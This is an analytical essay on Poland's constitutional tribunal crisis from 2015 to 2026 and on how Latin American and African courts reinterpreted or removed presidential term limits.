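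Three of those terms ended on 6 November, while the outgoing Sejm was still in office. The other two ended on 2 and 8 December, after the new Sejm had met. Choosing judges early was reasonable in itself, because in five of eight rounds of judicial elections between 2006 and 2010, the new judge took the oath only after the old one had left. But that does not explain why one parliament should fill seats that would fall vacant under the next. The Helsinki Foundation warned senators in June that the provision could be unconstitutional, but parliament kept it. On 8 October, 17 days before the general election, the Sejm elected all five judges.

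Each party then reversed its position on the law. PiS deputies had challenged it before the tribunal two days before the election, but withdrew the challenge after winning. A week later, Civic Platform deputies filed a partly identical challenge to the law their own majority had passed. PiS probably withdrew because a tribunal ruling was unlikely to give it more than the two December seats, whereas a Sejm vote could give it all five. Civic Platform probably hoped that a ruling would save the other three.

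The new majority moved quickly:

- On 20 November, an amendment to the law on the tribunal passed through the Senate, received Duda's signature and appeared in the official journal, all on the same day.
- On 25 November, the Sejm declared the October elections void.
- On 30 November, the tribunal called on the Sejm not to elect anyone until it had ruled.
- On 2 December, the Sejm elected five judges of its own. Duda, who had refused to swear in the October judges, took the oaths of four of them that night.
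- On 3 December, the tribunal gave its ruling. Duda swore in the fifth judge early on 9 December, hours before the tribunal ruled on the November amendment.

The tribunal held that the old Sejm could lawfully fill the three November seats but not the two December ones. Two of the five PiS judges could therefore stay, but the other three had taken seats to which other judges had already been lawfully elected. Poles call these three *dublerzy*, or understudies. The tribunal also held that the president must accept an elected judge's oath without delay, a point that became important again eleven years later.

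PiS has never accepted this. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, sets out the party's argument that all five of its appointments were lawful, because they corrected the defeated side's attempt to entrench its influence, and that the tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction. The argument about the appointments is sound for the two December seats, which the tribunal let PiS fill. It is much weaker for the other three, because the Sejm that had elected judges to those seats was still in office when they fell vacant. On jurisdiction, PiS is right that Article 188 lets the tribunal review laws and does not mention individual appointments, and in January 2016 the tribunal discontinued a case about the Sejm's resolutions. But the December ruling concerned the transitional provision of a statute, which the tribunal does have the power to review.

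### A quorum of thirteen

The tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, refused to recognise the three understudies. Without them, the tribunal could have at most twelve working judges. PiS submitted a new procedural statute to the Sejm on 15 December 2015, and the Sejm held its final vote on 22 December. The statute took effect as soon as Duda signed it.

The statute required at least 13 judges for a full-bench ruling, so the tribunal could not form a full bench without admitting one of the judges PiS had elected to seats already lawfully filled. It raised the majority for such rulings to two-thirds, although under Article 190 of the constitution the tribunal decides "by a majority of votes". It also required the judges to take cases in order of arrival, which put any challenge to a new PiS law at the back of the queue.

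On 12 January 2016, Rzepliński assigned cases to the two PiS judges whose seats were not in dispute, which brought the working bench to twelve. On 9 March, the twelve judges struck the statute down without following the procedure it set. They reasoned that a court cannot apply a procedure while deciding whether that procedure is valid, and that Article 195 makes the tribunal's judges subject only to the constitution. The government replied that the judges had ignored a law in force, so they had produced no judgment and there was nothing to publish.

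Under Article 190, a ruling must appear immediately in the official journal and takes effect on the day it appears. The government prints the journal, and it kept the statute in force by declining to print the ruling, a plain case of non-application. The constitution required publication but named nobody who could carry it out if the government refused. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, considered publication of this ruling essential to ending the crisis, according to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *The Venice Commission Criticizes New Polish Constitutional Tribunal Act*.

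In July 2016, PiS passed another statute that restored the simple majority. *New Polish law on constitutional tribunal gives excessive power to parliament* (Council of Europe, 2016) calls such improvements too limited, because other provisions would considerably delay and obstruct the tribunal's work. The tribunal struck down parts of this law as well, and the government again did not publish the ruling.

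The entrenched text had not changed. It guaranteed that the tribunal would exist and that its rulings would be final, but it let an ordinary parliamentary majority set the quorum and the order of cases, and it left the publication of rulings to the government. A company would leave the same gap if its charter entrenched an oversight board but let management set the board's quorum and decide which findings to release.

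### December 2016 and the rulings that followed

Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016. Under the constitution, the Polish president appoints the head of the tribunal from candidates proposed by the judges' general assembly, so the older judges, who were still in the majority, should have been able to propose one of their own. But a new statute created the post of acting president, and Duda gave it to Julia Przyłębska, who held one of the two undisputed PiS seats. She admitted the judges in the three disputed PiS seats to the assembly, most of the older judges refused to vote, and Duda appointed her head of the tribunal from the resulting list the next day. Critics have contested her appointment on procedural grounds ever since.

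The head of the tribunal decides which judges hear which cases, so the post gave its holder more power than a single vote among fifteen judges. PiS also filled the other seats as they became vacant. In December 2019 two of its politicians, Krystyna Pawłowicz and Stanisław Piotrowicz, moved straight from the Sejm to the tribunal, as Maria Skóra recounts in Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

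Skóra cites two rulings as evidence that the tribunal had become a partisan tool. One, in October 2020, came on a motion mostly from PiS deputies and struck down the provision that allowed abortion in cases of severe foetal defects, the ground for nearly all legal abortions in Poland. The ruling gave opponents of abortion what they had failed to get from parliament four years earlier, when the Sejm voted down a stricter abortion law after large protests. Protests followed again, and the government waited three months to publish the ruling, so withholding publication was useful to it even when the court was on its side.

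In October 2021, at the prime minister's request, the tribunal held that parts of the European Union's founding treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution. The EU's highest court had been using that treaty to review changes to the Polish judiciary, so the ruling gave the government a domestic legal reason to resist that review.

The EU ruling is the more troubling of the two by Landau and Dixon's test of the democratic minimum core. The abortion ruling took away a legal right that many Polish women had relied on, but it did not make elections less fair or free the government from a check on its power. The EU ruling attacked one of the few remaining checks and came close to the strong form of abusive review, in which judges themselves dismantle such checks.

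### The judicial council

PiS used the same method on the ordinary courts. Poland's president appoints judges on the proposal of the National Council of the Judiciary. Article 187 of the constitution gives the council 25 members, 15 of them "chosen from amongst the judges" of the various courts. It does not specify who chooses these 15, and it leaves the procedure to statute. Judges had always chosen them, until a law of December 2017 gave the choice to the Sejm. Politicians then chose or supplied 23 of the 25 members, up from eight.

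The government could claim that it had complied with every word of Article 187, but Poland's Supreme Court disagreed about what the article required. The court found in 2019 that the council was not impartial and independent, and in 2022 that it no longer matched its constitutional role (Ptak, 2026, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*). By then the council was proposing judges all over the country, and the status of about 3,000 judges is now in doubt.

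Some judges began to question whether these new colleagues were properly appointed. A law that took effect in 2020, which critics called the "muzzle law", made it a disciplinary offence for judges to question the appointments. It helped protect the earlier appointments by discouraging the people best placed to challenge them.

### A new government without the presidency

PiS lost its majority in October 2023. Donald Tusk, a former prime minister, formed a coalition that stretched from the left to the centre right and held 248 seats in the Sejm. The coalition could pass statutes, but it was 59 votes short of amending the constitution and 28 short of the three-fifths needed to override a veto by Duda, who was still president.

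The first justice minister, Adam Bodnar, a law professor and former ombudsman, tried to reform the tribunal through parliament. The Sejm passed a resolution declaring three of the 2015 appointments flawed, and in July 2024 parliament approved an overhaul of the tribunal. Among other things, it would have barred anyone who had been a politician in the previous four years from becoming a judge there. Instead of signing the law, Duda referred it to the captured tribunal it was meant to reform, and the tribunal blocked it in July 2025.

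The coalition hoped for a more helpful president after the 2025 election, but Karol Nawrocki, the PiS-backed candidate, won. Skóra thinks this closed any standard legislative path to reform.

Meanwhile, the government refused to publish the tribunal's rulings, as PiS had done in 2016. It also left vacancies on the court unfilled until 2026. By early November of that year, 85 rulings had not appeared in the official journal, according to the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski. He is a former senior prosecutor close to PiS who succeeded Przyłębska in 2024.

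The government argues that the understudies and their successors, along with the flawed appointments of Przyłębska and Święczkowski, compromised the whole tribunal, so its rulings are invalid. Judgments from two European courts support the claim that the tribunal was not lawfully constituted. PiS and Nawrocki reply that no government may pick which rulings to recognise.

The PiS government made the same kind of argument in 2016, claiming that the judges had not sat lawfully and so there was no judgment to publish. Tusk's government has better legal authority for its position. PiS relied on a statute it had just written to stop the tribunal from sitting, while Tusk can cite the tribunal's own ruling of December 2015 and courts outside Poland. But the contamination argument covers every ruling, including those by panels with no understudy on them. It also lets the executive decide which courts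 count, even though the tribunal is supposed to review the executive's laws.

The policy has hurt people who had no part in the dispute. In *„Przejęcie Trybunału na rympał”. TK nie będzie jeszcze bardziej*, the legal journalist Sławomir Wikariak (2026) cites a recent Supreme Administrative Court decision under which citizens who win at the tribunal cannot use the ruling to reopen their cases unless the government publishes it.

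### The oaths

In March 2026 the coalition changed course and began to fill the vacancies. By September the Sejm had elected eight judges, a majority of the court's fifteen. If all eight had taken office normally, the capture would have ended as judges' nine-year terms expired, without any new law. Nawrocki swore in three and refused the other five.

The last of the five, Maciej Berek, was the hardest to defend. He had been a minister until August, and Tusk had called him his "right-hand man" (Tilles 2026, *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge*). The coalition's own 2024 law would have barred him, and some of its deputies opposed him publicly. Tusk argued that Berek's role in government had been technocratic and nonpartisan. That may be a fair description of the job, but the government had promised to keep politicians off the court and was now justifying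 an exception for one of its own.

The five judges took their oaths in the Sejm without the president. Święczkowski would not let them work, and in September prosecutors charged tribunal officials with keeping new judges out of the building (Tilles, 2026, *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges*).

Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, made the legal case for the oaths in an interview with the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, *Sędzia Korwin-Piotrowska chodzi na pilates* (2026). She argued that the constitution has the Sejm choose the tribunal's judges and sets no other condition for taking office. A statute requires the judges to swear an oath to the nation, but it gives the president no power to accept or refuse that oath.

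Her opponents say that people whom the president has not sworn in are not judges, and that the five in effect renounced their offices by using an improper ceremony. Szczerbiak reports their claim that the constitution itself requires an oath before the president. The constitution's articles on the tribunal's judges do not mention an oath, so Korwin-Piotrowska is right that the requirement comes from statute. But the statute says that judges take the oath *wobec* the president, which can mean "in the presence of" or "towards" the president. Święczkowski insists on the first meaning, while the five, who used the same word in their ceremony, relied on the second.

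The first reading is more natural and matches past practice, but it does not imply that a president may choose which judges to admit. The tribunal had said in December 2015 that the president must accept the oath without delay, so Nawrocki was probably breaching a duty that nobody could enforce. Duda had also used the oath, which the drafters treated as ceremonial, as a veto. He relied on the same gap to keep out the three judges lawfully elected in October 2015, who never took their seats.

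### The suspension

On Friday 30 October 2026, Korwin-Piotrowska ordered a one-month suspension of Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, and declared herself in charge. Police surrounded the court. *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (Tilles, 2026) describes how officers kept Święczkowski out, although his supporters had opened a way through the fence with a power tool. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal for a state visit, turned his plane around and entered the building that night. He said the constitutional order had been violated, and the opposition called it a coup.

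Korwin-Piotrowska explains in Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK. „Wybraliśmy termin, który będzie najmniej dotkliwy”* (2026) that her group chose an afternoon when Święczkowski was out of Warsaw and Nawrocki was on his way abroad because they thought this would do the least social harm.

She warned in the order that the court might run out of money and cease to function, because Święczkowski had excluded four of the new judges from the general assembly, which therefore could not adopt the tribunal's budget for 2027. She also accused him of manipulating the panels that heard cases. She based the order on Article 130 of the law on ordinary courts, which allows an immediate suspension in urgent cases, and on a rule that lets the judge with the longest legal career lead the tribunal when its president cannot.

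The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski disputes this in Rzeczpospolita's *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026). Under Article 130, only the justice minister may suspend the president of a court. He thinks legislators left out the court's other judges on purpose, because someone who might gain from the suspension should not order it. The justice minister has no supervisory power over the tribunal, so in Radajewski's view nobody can use Article 130 against its president. Relying on the seniority rule is also difficult, because it applies only if no judge authorised by the president can take over. Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o Trybunał Konstytucyjny. Święczkowski już w kwietniu podpisał ważne upoważnienie* (2026) describes an April document in which Święczkowski authorised Piotrowicz to do so.

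Other lawyers disagreed with one another in Rzeczpospolita's *„Prawo nie zna takiej konstrukcji”. Prawnicy o odsunięciu prezesa Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026). Jacek Zaleśny, of the University of Warsaw, said only the general assembly could suspend the tribunal's president. Jerzy Stępień, a former president of the tribunal, saw a possible formal basis for the order but wanted a deeper analysis before taking a position.

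Zaleśny's answer works less well in practice than on paper, because Święczkowski decided who could attend the assembly and had kept out the judges most likely to vote against him. That explains why the new judges looked for another route, but it does not give them the legal power they needed. Their case for the suspension is considerably weaker than their case for the oaths.

Korwin-Piotrowska then convened her own general assembly. Eight judges came, all elected by the current Sejm. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten judges on a court of 15, but her supporters lowered it to eight by counting only twelve judges. They excluded Święczkowski and Sochański because she had suspended them, and the last remaining understudy because he had never been a lawful judge.

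The eight people present made a quorum only if all three exclusions counted. With only the two suspensions, the quorum would have been nine, and with only the understudy's exclusion, it would have been ten. The assembly's validity therefore depended on an order that one of the eight had just signed. If Nawrocki was right that five of them had never become judges, only three judges were in the room. In 2026, as in the dispute over the quorum of thirteen ten years earlier, the two sides were arguing about the number of lawful judges in order to decide whether a meeting counted.

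### From November to early December 2026

Tusk kept asking for the ordinary solution, urging Nawrocki on 2 November to confirm the judges, as Euronews' *Polish PM urges president to confirm judges amid constitutional crisis* (2026) reported. Nawrocki did not confirm them, and the new leadership proceeded without him.

On 17 November, the judges lifted Święczkowski's immunity from prosecution but refused to allow his detention. According to The Straits Times' *Polish Constitutional Tribunal judges strip immunity from contested tribunal president* (2026), prosecutors want to charge him over the use of surveillance and classified material when he was national prosecutor, and accuse him and Sochański of exceeding their authority by keeping out the new judges. Under the constitution, only the tribunal can lift a tribunal judge's immunity. That rule protects judges from the government, but here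 it let whoever controlled the tribunal expose a rival to prosecution.

The day before, Poland's central bank had frozen the tribunal's accounts because it could not tell who was entitled to make transfers. One reason Korwin-Piotrowska had given for the suspension was the risk that the tribunal would lose access to its money.

On 26 November, a disciplinary panel of three judges extended Święczkowski's suspension to twelve months. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026), his lawyers argued that two of the panel's members, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, were not judges because they had sworn their oaths in the Sejm. The lawyers also said that the third, Magdalena Bentkowska, would be judging her own case. A hearing about Sochański did not go ahead because a member of that panel had taken leave.

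Nawrocki then vetoed the government's bill on the 3,000 judges whom the remade judicial council had proposed, Ptak reported on 1 December. The bill was meant to settle the status of these judges and their rulings, which the veto leaves in doubt. Nawrocki said it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's constitutional power to appoint them. His position has some force, since a president formally appointed each of them and the constitution says that judges are not removable. The government answers that a judge nominated by an unlawful council was never properly appointed, so the protection against removal does not apply.

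On 4 December, the same eight judges met again and resolved to assign pending cases in alphabetical order of the judges' names, with exceptions only for stated reasons. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports that the two camps disagree about the size of the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171 cases, while Święczkowski, who still calls himself president of the tribunal, said only about 300 really awaited a decision. Much of the difference comes from cases still in preliminary checks, which he leaves out.

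The alphabetical rule is an improvement if the judges keep to it, because it makes it harder for the tribunal's leader to pick friendly panels. But the new leadership is already under pressure to be useful. Rzeczpospolita quotes Tusk as saying that the tribunal should speak on abortion, since the president had vetoed even a return to the old compromise. One of the paper's columnists complained that the government had begun to treat the tribunal as another tier of the legislature, a complaint much like the one PiS's opponents made in 2020.

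### The two repairs

Hungary and Poland both elected governments that had promised to undo their predecessors' work. The means available to them were very different.

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Winning side's share of seats | 70% | 54% |
| Votes to amend the constitution | two-thirds of one chamber, which it had | two-thirds of the Sejm and a Senate majority, which it lacked |
| Holdover president | signed the amendment that removed him | blocked reforms and refused oaths |
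| Constitutional court | could not review the amendment's content | blocked the law meant to reform it |
| Main methods | constitutional amendments | non-publication, oaths in the Sejm, suspension |
| Outcome | main changes in force about three months after the election | two rival tribunal presidents three years after the election |

Tisza's repair was fast and fairly clearly legal. Because almost nothing could stop it, the twelve-year limit on members of parliament passed with the rest. Tusk's coalition could not have imposed such a limit and had to look for gaps in the existing rules. This led to police around a courthouse and a dispute over a quorum that half of Poland's politicians consider invented.

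Poland's hard amendment rule explains only part of this. PiS had captured the tribunal and the judicial council by statute, so in principle a later government could have repaired much of the damage by statute too, but the presidential veto prevented it. PiS had been subject to the same veto, but the president was an ally throughout its eight years in power. If Tusk's side had won the presidency in 2025, the constitution would have been just as hard to amend, but the government could have sworn in all eight judges in the ordinary way.

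The amendment rule did stop PiS from enlarging the tribunal, lengthening its judges' terms or writing its victories over the court into the constitution, as Fidesz had done in the Fourth Amendment. Both sides in Poland still argue from the 1997 text. But they could not determine from it who the tribunal's judges were, and the tribunal, which should have settled the question, was itself in dispute.

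Poland elects a new parliament in 2027, and Nawrocki's term runs until 2030. If PiS and its allies win even a bare majority, they will again hold both the Sejm and the presidency. They already maintain that five of the eight new judges hold no office and that Święczkowski's suspension had no legal effect, so they could replace those judges without passing a new law. In Hungary, a party that wanted to reverse Tisza's amendments would first need to win two-thirds of the seats.

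## Presidential term limits: courts that read clear rules away

The dispute over the Polish judges' oath depended partly on a word with two meanings. A presidential term limit gives lawyers much less to argue about because it is mostly a number. Some constitutions also forbid amending it. If judges can reinterpret even a rule like this, clear drafting alone won't protect an entrenched rule.

One of the main findings of *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) was that no president since 2000 had simply ignored a term limit. The paper gives China as an example. Its government routinely violates the free speech clause in its constitution without amending it. But when Xi Jinping wanted to stay beyond ten years, the legislature first removed the term limit, by 2,958 votes to two.

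### Sixty attempts to stay

In 106 countries with presidential term limits, Versteeg and colleagues identified 234 occasions between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, or about one in four. Their headline figure of one in three is higher because it covers only presidents who reached the end of their term. Excluding the strongest democracies raises that figure to about half.

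An amendment bill or a court case counted as an attempt. So did an informal plan, if the president took concrete steps and the plan caused unrest. Donald Trump's joke about becoming president for life did not count. In six of the 60 cases, the person who stood to gain was a former or future president.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
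| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The success rates for every method except amendment are unreliable because they rest on few cases. The rates also measure legal success, which may not keep a president in office. In Senegal, judges appointed by President Abdoulaye Wade let him run for a third term in 2012, but he lost the election.

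Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court that stopped an attempt. Courts helped in some way in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Public resistance was a much better defence, accounting for 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and President Horacio Cartes gave up his plan in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción. In Malawi in 2002, President Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians but still fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority he needed, after eight members of his own party campaigned against him.

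Versteeg and colleagues conclude that building broad resistance movements might work better than trusting courts. They may be right, but a list of attempts is a poor measure of deterrence. They acknowledge that presidents who expect to lose an amendment vote seldom try, and the same is presumably true of presidents who expect to lose in court. Their evidence shows that courts rarely stop a president who has already decided to go ahead, but it is little help in estimating how many never tried because the courts were independent or the amendment rule was strict.

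A strict amendment rule can also work against term limits. Togo requires four-fifths of its legislature to approve an amendment, or two-thirds followed by a referendum, and this requirement obstructed efforts to restore term limits.

More recent counts cover only Africa. *Holding the Line* (2026), by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, reports that as of January 2026, 16 sub-Saharan countries had consistently respected their term limits, while 20 had circumvented or removed them. An essay in the Journal of Democracy counts only 14 African countries that have eliminated or extended limits since 2002, but NDI also includes other methods, such as the two-year extension of a presidential term in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some leaders also face age limits. Freedom House (2026) reports that Djibouti's lawmakers removed the presidential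 age limit in October 2025 so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, president since 1999, could run for a sixth term.

### Colombia and the unconstitutional amendment

Colombia's court relied on the doctrine that a constitutional amendment can be unconstitutional. The usual justification is that the people created the constitution and delegated only the power to amend it, so a legislature may alter the constitution but not destroy or replace it. Some constitutions list provisions that nobody may amend, while in other countries judges have inferred such limits from the constitution as a whole.

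In the Kesavananda case in 1973, India's Supreme Court struck down part of an amendment that Indira Gandhi's government had passed to put certain matters beyond judicial review. The next day, Gandhi passed over three senior judges from the majority and promoted a dissenter to chief justice.

The obvious objection to the doctrine is that it lets judges overrule even the large majorities that amendments require. Landau and Dixon accept a limited form of the doctrine, as protection against changes that threaten the democratic minimum core. They want judges to compare their conclusions with practice in other democracies, partly as a check on the judges' motivated reasoning. They think the doctrine can at least slow some would-be autocrats, though they don't expect it to stop all of them. They think it works best where courts are already strong and independent, and where parties or civic groups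 will support a ruling.

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, when the constitution allowed a single term. In 2004 Congress passed an amendment that let him run for a second, and the Constitutional Court upheld it. The judges reasoned that voters would still have a free choice, that other institutions would keep their oversight powers, and that the president would gain no new ones.

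Uribe's supporters then proposed a referendum on a third term. Congress approved the plan, and some reports had put his approval rating as high as 90 percent. On 26 February 2010, the court blocked the referendum. By seven votes to two, it found procedural defects. By five votes to four, it also held that a third term would amount to replacing the constitution, because the president would gain too much power over the institutions meant to check him. Only a constituent assembly could make such a change. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

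The vote makes this case less clearly the doctrine's great success than scholars often suggest. The procedural defects were enough to stop this referendum, and Congress had almost no time to correct them because the election was only three months away. The doctrine mattered mainly because it ruled out a later attempt by the same route.

The ruling still allowed Uribe to seek a new constitution, a gap Landau pointed out in 2013, but he didn't try. Versteeg and colleagues think presidents rarely start a constituent assembly just to escape a term limit, because assemblies are hard to control. When Robert Mugabe called for one in Zimbabwe, the resulting constitution included term limits for the first time.

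### Nicaragua and Honduras

Daniel Ortega's allies in Nicaragua used the same doctrine to remove presidential term limits. The constitution banned consecutive terms and allowed no more than two in a lifetime. Ortega had governed in the 1980s and returned to office in 2007, so both rules barred him from running in 2011. He lacked the votes in Congress to amend them.

In October 2009, judges of Nicaragua's Supreme Court held that the presidential term limit was an unconstitutional amendment. The limit had been added to the 1987 constitution in 1995, and the judges ruled that the original drafters' intentions took priority over later changes. They also held that constitutional values outrank constitutional rules, and that the limit violated equality because legislators had no term limits. The judges ruled at a night session that only Ortega's supporters on the court knew about, with pro-government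 substitutes in place of three of the chamber's six judges.

If values always outrank rules, a clear rule gives no more protection than a vague one, because almost any precise limit restricts somebody's freedom or treats two groups differently, and a judge can set that value against it. Ortega won in 2011, and by 2014 he had enough votes to abolish the limit by amendment.

The Nicaraguan judges could at least point out that their limit was a later addition, whereas the Honduran limit had been in the constitution from the start. The 1982 text allowed one four-year term and made that rule unamendable. Anyone who advocated changing it faced a ten-year ban from public office and could lose their citizenship. The penal code added five to ten years in prison for promoting re-election. In 2009, soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya after he pushed for a popular vote on a new constitution, which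 his opponents saw as a bid to stay in power.

A former president and 15 members of Congress challenged these provisions. On 22 April 2015, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court held both the limit and the penalties unconstitutional. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) calls the case puzzling because the usual justification for the doctrine does not fit it. There was no amendment, so no legislature had exceeded a delegated power.

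The judges relied on human rights treaties instead. They reasoned that Honduras had ratified several of these before 1982, so the drafters of the constitution had to respect them. A restriction on political rights therefore needed a pressing social purpose and had to be proportionate to it. The chamber found that the limit was no longer proportionate because the country had since held ten successful elections. It added that when a constitution conflicts with human rights law, judges must apply whichever rule is more favourable to the person.

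The argument against the penalties was good, because a law that imprisons people for advocating a constitutional change is hard to reconcile with free speech. But the chamber could have struck down the penalties and kept the limit. The drafters had added the penalties as extra protection for the limit, but the penalties became the basis of the challengers' best argument. The principle of favouring the person does not settle the rest of the case. It helps a president who wants another term, but the opposition's candidates also have political rights, and they may have a fairer chance if the president has to leave.

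In December 2012, Congress had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges. Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress at the time. He was president of the country when the chamber ruled, and he won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

### Bolivia

Evo Morales took office as president of Bolivia in January 2006. His government's 2009 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms, but the Constitutional Tribunal later held that the term he had begun under the old constitution did not count. This allowed him to run again in 2014, although he had explicitly agreed not to.

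He needed a constitutional amendment to run again in 2019. In 2015 the tribunal allowed the government to use the easier of two amendment procedures, which avoided a constituent assembly but still required a referendum. Voters narrowly rejected the amendment in February 2016. His party said he would be its candidate anyway.

His allies then returned to the tribunal with a different argument. On 28 November 2017, it held that the limit violated the right to political participation under the American Convention on Human Rights, and that such treaties outranked the constitution. It also claimed that the constituent assembly had not really wanted a limit, although the constitution contained one in four articles. According to the tribunal, the assembly had originally planned unlimited re-election and accepted a limit only to get the constitution approved.

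That history may be accurate, but it supports the opposite conclusion. If the limit was a concession made to get the constitution approved, removing it takes back something the other side had bargained for. The tribunal's method would also put almost every negotiated rule at risk, because one of the parties usually wanted something else.

In *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, Dixon and Landau (2021) call the supposed human right to unlimited re-election "bogus". The Organization of American States asked the Venice Commission to examine the claim, and the Commission found no support for such a right in international law. It noted that countries' practice on term limits varies widely, and that the dangers of indefinite rule justify the limits.

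Morales ran in 2019 and resigned that November amid protests over alleged electoral fraud. In 2021, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention, advised that the convention contains no right to indefinite re-election. In December 2023, Bolivia's own tribunal abandoned its 2017 position. By then Morales was competing with President Luis Arce for control of their party, so the reversal benefited the sitting president, as the original ruling had. The new ruling was better law, but it does not prove that the tribunal had become independent.

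### El Salvador

El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and made the principle of alternation in office unamendable. President Nayib Bukele's party held a two-thirds majority in the new legislature that first met on 1 May 2021. That day, the legislature dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and replaced them. In September, the new judges ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term if he took leave six months before it began. He took leave and won re-election in February 2024.

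At the time of the ruling, two successive legislatures had to approve an amendment, so even a party with a large majority had to wait for an election in which voters could object. The ruling let Bukele stay in office in the meantime. In January 2025, the legislature changed the amendment rule so that a three-quarters majority could act without waiting for the next election. That July, it abolished the term limit and extended presidential terms from five years to six. According to the encyclopedia entry *Term limit*, the change takes effect after the 2027 presidential election.

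In both Nicaragua and El Salvador, the court ruled first, and the amendment followed once the president's party could pass it. The delay built into El Salvador's amendment rule might have worked if the court had upheld the limit until the next election. Bukele was extremely popular, so he might well have got his amendment eventually, but he would first have had to leave office or break the limit openly.

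### When a ruling counts as abusive

Landau and Dixon define abusive judicial review as judicial review that intentionally undermines the minimum core of electoral democracy. The word "intentionally" excludes judges who make an honest mistake and judges who give way in one case because they believe a confrontation would destroy the court.

They classify Bolivia's 2015 ruling as the weak form, because the tribunal approved what politicians had decided, and the 2017 ruling as the strong form, because the judges removed the limit themselves after voters had refused to change it.

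Costa Rica shows why a court's reasoning is not enough to tell whether its ruling is abusive. In 2003, its Supreme Court struck down a ban on any re-election, using arguments much like those that other Latin American courts used later. The ruling helped Óscar Arias, a former president who wanted to return to office. But it left in place an older ban on consecutive terms, and nobody was dismantling the other checks on power. Landau and Dixon do not consider the ruling abusive, and they regard Honduras as a less clear case than Nicaragua or Bolivia.

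Ecuador's court allowed President Rafael Correa's supporters to abolish term limits through the legislature, without the referendum that the opposition demanded. Protests followed, and Correa did not run in the next election. Voters still had enough power to undo the change, and they restored the limits in a 2018 referendum held by his successor, Lenín Moreno.

Burundi is harder to fit into the definition. Its constitution required the president to be "elected by universal direct suffrage" for a term renewable once. The legislature had chosen Pierre Nkurunziza for his first term, under a special procedure for the period after the civil war. In 2015 his party argued that this term did not count toward the limit, and the Constitutional Court agreed. The court's vice-president refused to sign the ruling, fled the country and said that judges had received death threats before changing their votes.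 Landau and Dixon include coerced judges in their account, but it seems odd to say that a judge who votes in fear of being killed intends to damage democracy, when that intention belonged mainly to whoever made the threats.

Burundi's judges also had an easier text to work with than the others, because the limit of two terms was clear but the wording left some room to argue about which terms counted. An AI developer's safety framework could have a similar gap if it banned the deployment of a dangerous model but let the company decide whether internal use counted as deployment.

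### Why the Colombian ruling held

Uribe shared the power to choose Colombia's Constitutional Court judges. The Senate elected them for single eight-year terms from shortlists. The president drew up only a third of the shortlists, and the Supreme Court and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, drew up the rest.

Voters elected the judges of Bolivia's tribunal, which made the system look more democratic, but the legislature, dominated by Morales's party, chose the candidates by a two-thirds vote. Four of the seven judges elected in 2011 had previously held posts in his administration. In 2014 the legislature began impeachment proceedings against three judges who had ruled against the government, and all three eventually lost their seats. As in Poland, the fight over who sat on the court largely determined its later decisions.

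Timing also mattered. Uribe had been in office for less than eight years when the Colombian court ruled against him, while Morales had governed for almost twelve by the 2017 decision. The longer a president stays, the more members of other institutions he can choose, so the Colombian court was right to worry about what a third term would do to them. It had accepted a second term and stopped the third while it could still expect its ruling to be obeyed. But a president who can replace the judges quickly does not need a long time in office to get a favourable ruling. Bukele's new judges ruled in his favour four months after their appointment.

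A president may defy a court that enforces a term limit. Niger's constitution made its two-term limit unamendable, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court held that President Mamadou Tandja could not use a referendum to stay in office for three more years. Tandja dissolved parliament, replaced the court and ruled by decree. He then held the referendum and won a reported 90 percent of the vote, with the opposition boycotting. The army overthrew him in February 2010. Niger's judges had a more explicit text to rely on than Colombia's, but their president was willing to remove them.

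Uribe probably had less reason to fight the ruling. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, was ready to run and won the presidency that year, so Uribe's supporters could obey the court and still keep power. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him, and the amendments failed without help from judges. Ortega and Morales had no comparable rival within their parties when their courts ruled. The effects of divided elites and independent judges are hard to separate, though, because a party that one leader dominates is also more likely to interfere with the courts.

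### Limits that let presidents return

Honduras and Niger tried to protect term limits by making them stricter, Honduras with penalties and Niger with an unamendable clause. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) suggest a softer rule that bans consecutive terms but lets a president run again later. They argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey this rule because they can hope to return, and that other political forces can grow stronger in the meantime. Dixon and Landau therefore doubt that the American limit, which bars a president for life after two elected terms, is the best model.

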